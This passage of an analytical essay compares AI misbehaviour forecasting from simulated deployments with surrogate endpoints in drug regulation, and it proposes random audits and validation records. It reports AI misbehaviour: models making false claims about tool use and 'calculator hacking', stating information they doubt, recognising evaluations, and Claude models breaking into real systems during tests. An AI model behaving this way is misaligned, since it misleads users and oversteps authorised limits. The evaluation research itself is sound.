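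The researchers applied this to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, help with violent crime and false claims about the use of a tool. The sample left out business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files.

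The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at how the model had behaved in real use. But they had revised the method after the model's release, so the forecasts were not strictly pre-release. They applied the method to the earlier models in retrospect.

They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was Challenging Prompts, a standard OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other was to assume that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been in the previous model.

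### When the simulation predicted the direction of change

Knowing whether a problem will get better or worse helps in deciding whether to release a model. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16 of 27.

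The two methods disagreed about five of the 13 large changes, and the simulation was right each time. Three of those cases concerned extremist content. Challenging Prompts found no such failures in any of the models, so it could not predict a change in either direction, which is a common problem with pass/fail tests that every model passes. In real use, the rate of these failures was no more than 5 per 100,000 replies, but it still rose and fell between models.

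Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The other nine are retrospective and therefore weaker evidence, because researchers who already know the outcome may choose a method that happens to fit it.

### A high correlation and a simpler forecast

Across 60 combinations of a category and a model, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. Any method that can tell common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour will achieve a high correlation, because the categories differ so much in how common they are. Of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, 322 presented information as true despite signs in the model's reasoning that it was not, and about 5 contained extremist content.

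Across the 20 categories with published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates. Assuming that the rates haven't changed since GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87. The simulation's high correlation is therefore weak evidence that it can predict the effect of changing the model.

Trial-level association instead concerns changes, so here we compare the change that the simulation predicted in each category with the change that occurred. For GPT-5.4, the correlation is only about 0.39 (an R² of about 0.16), but it would be about 0.73 without one category that the simulation predicted badly. These figures are rough, and the researchers don't report them. Both changes start from the same measured rate for GPT-5.2, so any chance error in that rate would inflate the correlation.

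| Replies per 100,000 that show the behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would become about three times as common, but it also predicted changes that did not happen, including one in hiding uncertainty. Overall, it was no more accurate than assuming that each category's previous rate would continue (p = 0.66), although it did better in 11 of the 20 categories. It beat the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, where a forecast matters most, but in only 3 of the 9 with small ones. However, someone who has to decide before release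 doesn't know which categories will have large changes.

The overall comparison also depends on how the researchers scored errors. They had chosen this formula in advance:

loss = −[θ × ln(p) + (1 − θ) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast and θ is the share of real replies that show the behaviour. A lower loss is better. The formula suits counts of rare events, but common categories affect the total more. The simulation underestimated made-up facts 2.5-fold and calculator hacking 21-fold, but the error on made-up facts added more to its loss relative to the previous-rate method. Neither the formula nor the number of categories won reflects how serious each kind of misbehaviour is.

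The comparison with Challenging Prompts was more favourable (p = 0.047). The researchers do not count this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected errors in the data after seeing the results. Before the corrections, the p-value was 0.006.

### The behaviour that the simulation missed

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for information. The problem became three times as common, although the forecast of 1.7 was below GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 and so implied a decrease.

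The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own period of use, so a change in what users were asking could not explain any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched real conditions perfectly. They have since fixed what they think was the main cause, a difference in how the simulation and the product generated replies.

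The simulation did better at discovering calculator hacking. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that model's release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common and which the researchers already knew about.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems that change. Running an unreleased agent on the real systems could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the systems' responses to the agent. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the files, examples of past responses and read-only access to some online services.

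They tested the result on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. An AI judge saw a real and a simulated session side by side and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing. A simulation that fools a judge could still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so the rates need a separate check.

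### Whether the model could tell it was a test

Real conversations give a model few clues that it is being evaluated. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify which records of its own behaviour came from evaluations.

| Source of the records | Judged to be an evaluation | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% |
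| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |

This substantially reduces the problem of a model behaving well only when it detects a test. GPT-5.2 seldom had reason to suspect a test in the simulation, and it suspected one about as rarely as in real use. The last column counts only suspicions written in the model's reasoning, so it would miss any left unwritten.

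Because these simulations are realistic, dangerous situations are rare in them. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a simulation of one million. A test for scheming puts the model in a dangerous situation every time, but the model usually recognises the test. Evaluators therefore need both kinds of test, though neither fully makes up for the other's weakness.

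### What the grader's label stands for

The outcome in OpenAI's study is a label that an AI grader gives to a reply. This is comparable to joint damage in arthritis, rather than disability. A harmful reply to a real user is a real event, as an erosion is, but the label does not show whether the user believed a false claim, acted on dangerous advice or lost anything as a result. The study therefore compares two measures of behaviour, one simulated and one real.

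The same grader, based on GPT-5, marks the replies from both the simulation and real use. If it misses a subtle kind of deception, it will miss it in both, and the forecast will look accurate. Schultzberg describes this problem of correlated errors. The researchers reused graders that OpenAI had already validated. But for deception, judging the model's intent often requires its written reasoning, and future models may reveal less in that reasoning.

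The biology trial had a more independent outcome, because laboratory instruments measured what participants had made. It was also closer to harm, since it recorded what people could do with a model's help. OpenAI's study had far more data, and its results apply to the whole product in ordinary use. But it provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT helps people make weapons.

### Using old public conversations

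Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing what they wrote. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 of these conversations for each of three models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

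A follow-up, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), included five models. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. That is accurate enough to separate common misbehaviour from rare, but not to tell whether a new model misbehaves twice as often as the old one. The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as false claims about tools, probably because few people used ChatGPT as an agent when the conversations took place.

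Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For 11 of the models, they also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings of these 11 models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

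WildChat might therefore pick up a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as making up facts and going along with bad requests. The two methods would then agree because they measure much the same thing, and we could learn little from either ranking about rare, serious failures. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the order of the models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so both judges could be biased towards OpenAI's style of reply.

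## Limiting the claim and checking it after release

Regulators and developers often have to decide on a drug or an AI system before anyone knows how well a proxy predicts harm. They can limit the damage from a wrong decision by claiming no more than the evidence supports and arranging to check the claim later. The FDA can approve a drug based on a proxy and require the company to show a clinical benefit afterwards. Japan's regulator, by contrast, approved denosumab only for the effect that trials had already shown.

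### Approval with a condition

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint. In return, the company commits to measuring the clinical benefit in studies it completes once the drug is on sale.

In its 1999 arthritis guidance, the FDA opened this route to drugs that significantly slow joint damage seen on X-rays in seriously affected patients. Its example of a large enough effect was a randomised trial in which most treated patients stay free of erosions while control patients develop several. The company had to decide beforehand how to measure the damage and how large a change would matter clinically. After approval, it had to promptly complete trials measuring symptoms or disability, which the FDA expected to be extensions of the one-year trials behind the approval.

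This condition could be hard to meet for a drug like denosumab, which slows erosion but does not relieve symptoms. A company would have to show that it reduces disability. By the larger of the two earlier estimates, the erosion that denosumab prevents in a year corresponds to 0.009 points on the HAQ-DI. If changes in that score have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a one-year trial would need about 49,000 patients per group to detect the difference. A ten-year trial might need about 500, but few patients would stay on a placebo that long.

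### How often later trials confirm a benefit

Most of the evidence on accelerated approval comes from cancer drugs, which received more than 80% of these approvals between 2010 and 2020 (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*). The proxy is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink, or the time until the disease worsens. The outcomes that matter to patients are survival and quality of life.

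*Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024) describes a study by Ian Liu and colleagues of 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 63% had become regular approvals, but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial. Companies had withdrawn 22%, and trials for the other 15% were still running after a median of 6.3 years.

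Twenty-nine of the 46 became regular approvals and 20 of the 46 showed a clinical benefit, so the FDA granted at least nine regular approvals without a demonstrated benefit.

This can happen because the FDA often accepts a proxy in the confirmatory trial too. Naci and colleagues cite research that found it did so for more than half of accelerated approvals. Such a trial can show more reliably that the drug affects the proxy, but it doesn't show whether patients live longer or feel better.

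The longer a confirmatory trial takes, the less reason there is to trust the original claim. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, trials that showed a high clinical benefit took a median of 2.3 years to complete, compared with 3.9 years for the others. This may be because large benefits become apparent sooner, so a delay does not prove that a drug fails. The FDA has become faster at removing drugs that fail, with the time to withdrawal falling from 9.9 to 3.6 years in Liu's study.

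Naci and colleagues estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the US public insurance for people aged 65 and over, received cancer drugs early through 90 accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. About 17% of these people received a drug for a use that was later withdrawn, and 45% for a use with a proven survival benefit.

The 45% may be slightly too high, because when a prescription could have been for several uses, the researchers assigned it to one with a survival benefit. But patients without a proven survival benefit may still have gained something, such as relief from symptoms.

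Early access added an estimated 76,164 years of life, 68% of them from three approvals. A regulator that refused to act on proxies would have delayed those three drugs along with the disappointing ones. The regulator could not have told them apart by the proxy alone, so the benefit of early approval depends on how quickly and strictly it follows up.

### A claim about erosions only

In September 2016 the drug company Daiichi Sankyo asked Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA) to approve denosumab for rheumatoid arthritis. PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2017) records how the claim narrowed during the review.

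| Stage | Proposed or approved use in rheumatoid arthritis |
|---|---|
| Company's application | Prevention of structural joint damage |
| Company's revised proposal | Inhibition of bone destruction in the joints |
| PMDA's proposal, April 2017 | Inhibition of progression of bone destruction |
| Approved wording | Inhibition of progression of bone erosion |

Daiichi Sankyo (2017) announced the approval on 3 July. RheumNow's *Denosumab Protects Against RA Erosions* (2019) reports that the drug slowed only erosions, not joint-space narrowing, so the PMDA asked for a narrower claim than the company's first wording. That wording had some basis, because denosumab had succeeded on the main outcome of its phase 3 trial, the total Sharp score. "Prevention" would also have been too strong, since erosions still got worse in 31% of patients given the drug every six months, compared with 41% on placebo.

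In its April review, the agency also proposed telling doctors that the trials had shown no improvement in symptoms or joint-space narrowing. It wanted them to prescribe denosumab mainly when bone damage continued despite proper treatment with drugs such as methotrexate, and always alongside such drugs.

The company had also wanted to let doctors choose injections every three months from the start for some patients. The PMDA allowed three-monthly injections only if erosion continued on six-monthly ones. The data did not show which patients needed the higher dose, and it might increase the risk of low blood calcium.

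The PMDA gave the drug ordinary rather than accelerated approval and did not make it conditional on a later trial of disability. It accepted the company's argument, based on published associations between erosion scores and the HAQ, that slower erosion helps preserve physical function. The label did not list preserved function as a benefit, but the PMDA still relied on a proxy when it judged the drug worth approving.

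Daiichi Sankyo then followed patients in ordinary care, as jRCT's *Specific Use Result Survey of PRALIA 60 mg Subcutaneous Injection Syringe* (2017) describes. Of 1,239 patients in the safety analysis, 3.0% had side effects that doctors attributed to the drug. These included low blood calcium in 1.2% and a serious jawbone condition in 0.5%. Erosion progressed in 71 (8.7%) of the 815 patients whose results the company could analyse for effectiveness.

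The survey had no control group, so it can't support the company's conclusion that denosumab reduced the progression of erosion. The effectiveness analysis also left out about a third of the patients included in the safety analysis. The survey is useful for finding side effects, but the evidence that denosumab slows erosion still comes from the randomised trials.

### Heart attacks and cancers

However well the arthritis scores predict disability, they miss heart attacks and cancers, just as they miss infections in patients on prednisolone.

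When the FDA approved the JAK inhibitor tofacitinib in 2012, it required the manufacturer, Pfizer, to run a safety trial. The trial, ORAL Surveillance, enrolled 4,362 patients whose arthritis was still active despite methotrexate. All were at least 50 and had at least one additional risk factor for heart disease, such as smoking or high blood pressure. The investigators randomly assigned them to one of two doses of tofacitinib or to a TNF blocker and followed them for a median of four years. Patients and doctors knew which drug each patient was taking.

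The American College of Cardiology's *Oral Rheumatoid Arthritis Trial* (2022) summarises the main results, and *Efficacy and Safety of Filgotinib in Rheumatoid Arthritis Patients* gives the number of patients affected.

| | Tofacitinib, both doses | TNF blocker | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 3.4% (98 patients) | 2.5% (37 patients) | 1.33 (0.91 to 1.94) |
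| Cancer, excluding most skin cancers | 4.2% (122 patients) | 2.9% (42 patients) | 1.48 (1.04 to 2.09) |

A hazard ratio of 1.33 means that events occurred at a 33% higher rate. To show that tofacitinib was not much riskier than a TNF blocker, Pfizer needed the upper end of each confidence interval to be below 1.8. Both were above that limit. The cancer result is also evidence of a real difference, because the whole interval is above 1. The cardiovascular result is less certain because its interval includes 1, which would mean no increase.

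The drugs controlled the arthritis about equally well, so activity scores alone would have given a doctor no reason to prefer either one. The investigators estimated that giving 55 such patients the lower dose of tofacitinib instead of a TNF blocker for five years would result in one additional case of cancer, and giving it to 113 would result in one additional cardiovascular event. Because the trial had no placebo group, the cardiovascular difference could mean that tofacitinib raises the risk or that TNF blockers lower it.

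An ordinary approval trial would almost certainly have missed this. In a 12-week trial with 300 similar patients per group, we would expect about 0.4 cardiovascular events on a TNF blocker and 0.6 on tofacitinib. ORAL Surveillance had enough events to compare because it was large and long, and enrolled people already at higher risk.

In response to these results, the FDA (2021) required its most prominent warning on tofacitinib and restricted the drug to patients who had not responded to a TNF blocker or could not tolerate one. It applied the same rules to baricitinib and upadacitinib, two other JAK inhibitors for arthritis. Neither had been through a similar trial, but the FDA reasoned that they might carry similar risks because they work in the same way.

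In Europe, the EMA's safety committee recommended that several groups take JAK inhibitors only if they have no suitable alternative. These include people aged 65 or over, long-term smokers, and people at increased risk of heart problems. The agency's main medicines committee endorsed the measures in January 2023 (EMA, 2023).

The review *JAK inhibitors and adverse cardiovascular events* discusses the ongoing debate over whether all JAK inhibitors share the cardiovascular risk. A similar mechanism is weak evidence that an untested drug is safe, but it can justify a warning. AI evaluators could treat classes of interventions the same way. If one kind of training improves a score while causing harm, they have reason to restrict similar training before testing each case.

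### When releases stop producing evidence

ORAL Surveillance took place because the FDA required it. An AI developer that starts to trust a score may stop measuring outcomes altogether.

Schultzberg points out that his own release rule creates this problem. In the customer-complaints example, the company measures the effect on customers only for the changes it still A/B tests, not for those it releases on their scores alone. He proves that the data from the tested changes are then compatible with any failure rate from 0% to 100% among the untested releases.

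He proposes choosing some of those releases at random and running an A/B test on them anyway, which he calls an audit. The choice is random because developers might otherwise pick the releases that looked safest. The audit can run alongside the release, so it need not cause a delay.

Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each round. From the seventh round on, the more a change raised the true score beyond 2 points, the worse its effect on customers was, as might happen if developers learned to please the AI judge. Without audits, the company still released about 19 changes per round untested. The rule was supposed to ensure that fewer than 10% of these releases failed to improve the outcome, but 31% failed, or about six per round.

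| Result of the simulation | No audits | 40% of untested releases audited |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the company detected the problem | 1.7% | 96% |
| Runs with a false alarm before the problem began | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| Failed releases per run after the problem began | 59 | 23 |

Without audits, the company looked for problems in the changes it was still testing and rarely found any. With audits, it typically noticed problems after three or four rounds and went back to testing every change. The audited company still released 23 failed changes per run, so audits limit the harm from a misleading score but do not prevent it.

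Audits also avoid one of the ethical problems with experiments on dangerous changes. The developer was already going to release the change to everyone, so withholding it from a random group exposes nobody to extra danger. That doesn't make the release itself acceptable, and if the possible harm is severe, the developer needs good evidence before the release.

### What eight audits can show

Suppose a developer releases 40 changes a year on their scores alone and audits 20% of them, which gives eight checks. If each change has a 10% chance of doing harm, the chance that none of the eight is harmful is

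0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

So the developer would see a clean record 43% of the time, even though about four of the year's releases did harm. The next table shows how that chance depends on the number of audits. Its last column gives the highest rate of harmful releases still plausible at the 95% level if every audit is clean.

| Share of releases audited | Audits per year | Chance of seeing no harm if 10% of releases do harm | Highest plausible rate after a clean year |
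|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 43% | 31% |
| 40% | 16 | 19% | 17% |
| 100% | 40 | 1.5% | 7% |

The developer would need 29 audits to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful release. At eight audits a year, that would take more than three and a half years, and the relationship between score and harm could change in that time.

These figures assume that an audit always detects any harm present. If it detects harm only 80% of the time, the chance of a clean year with eight audits rises from 43% to 51%. For rare harms, the detection rate would be much lower than 80% unless the audit covered a very large number of users. The developer should therefore choose the number and size of its audits according to the failure rate it could tolerate missing.

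### Incidents as evidence about a score

People outside a company can't run these audits, but they can compare incidents with the scores the company published earlier. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

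In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

These incidents are closer to harm than any test score, because the systems belonged to real organisations. They also complicate the usual worry about evaluation awareness, because the models did real harm while their instructions described the situation as a test. Nobody could have predicted this from a score for hacking ability, because when the task is to break into a system, a break-in counts as a success whether or not the system is real.

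To use the incidents as evidence, an evaluator would first look for an earlier score that covered the same behaviour, such as how often a model stops when it finds signs that a target is real. If no such score existed, the incidents show that the tests failed to measure this behaviour. If one did exist, the evaluator would also need to know how many test runs were accidentally connected to the internet.

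Suppose an earlier score implied that a model would enter a real system in 0.1% of such runs. In 400 runs, we would expect 0.4 incidents, and the chance of four or more would be below 1 in 1,000, so four incidents would be strong evidence against the score. In 40,000 runs, we would expect 40 incidents, so four would suggest that the score had been too pessimistic. Both run counts are invented. A claim that a model would never enter a real system is easier to check, because one incident refutes it.

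Companies can disclose only the incidents that someone notices and reports, so disclosed incidents are not a random sample. They can refute a claim of safety, but a year without disclosed incidents is weaker evidence of safety than a year of clean audits.

### A validation record for a refusal score

A developer could write a short record of what a score has been shown to predict and what would count against it. In an invented example, a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse more requests for help with scams, and its refusal rate on 1,000 test requests has risen from 90% to 96%.

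| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Outcome of interest | Money that people lose to scams written with the chatbot's help |
| Evidence on the measurement | The rise of 6 points has a margin of error of 2.2 points. A second grader agreed on 98% of replies. |
| Evidence from real use | In random samples of 1,000 real scam requests before and after the training, usable help fell from 14% to 9%. |
| Evidence on what people can do | In an experiment with 300 volunteers per version, 40% produced a convincing mock scam with the old version and 36% with the new one. The margin of error is 8 points. |
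| Evidence across changes | Two earlier changes have both a score and a measured outcome, too few to estimate a relationship. |
| Evidence on harm | None |
| Intervention class | Further refusal training of the same model. Filters, account bans and new models need their own evidence. |
| Blind spots | Requests in languages other than English, requests spread over several conversations, scammers who switch to another system, and legitimate requests that the chatbot wrongly refuses |
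| Permitted claim | "After this training, the chatbot gives usable help with fewer of the scam requests that users make in English." |
| Check after release | Audits of a random 40% of later updates to the refusal training, with a separate count of wrongly refused requests |
| Result that would withdraw the claim | After a year, the audits together show no significant fall in usable help, or the developer has not completed them. |

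The permitted claim is based on the samples from real use, in which usable help fell by 5 points, or about a third, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. Judged by the refusal rate alone, usable help would have appeared to fall by more than half, from 10% to 4% of requests.

The developer can't claim that the training makes scams harder to produce, because the experiment with volunteers was too small to tell. If the true difference is 4 points, settling the question would take about 2,400 volunteers per version. A claim that the training reduces fraud would need data on victims as well. The developer can claim only the measured effect, as in the PMDA's wording for denosumab.

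The record also lists unfinished audits as a reason to withdraw the claim. Otherwise the developer could keep making the claim for years by leaving the audits unfinished, as happened with some of the cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials were still running after six years.
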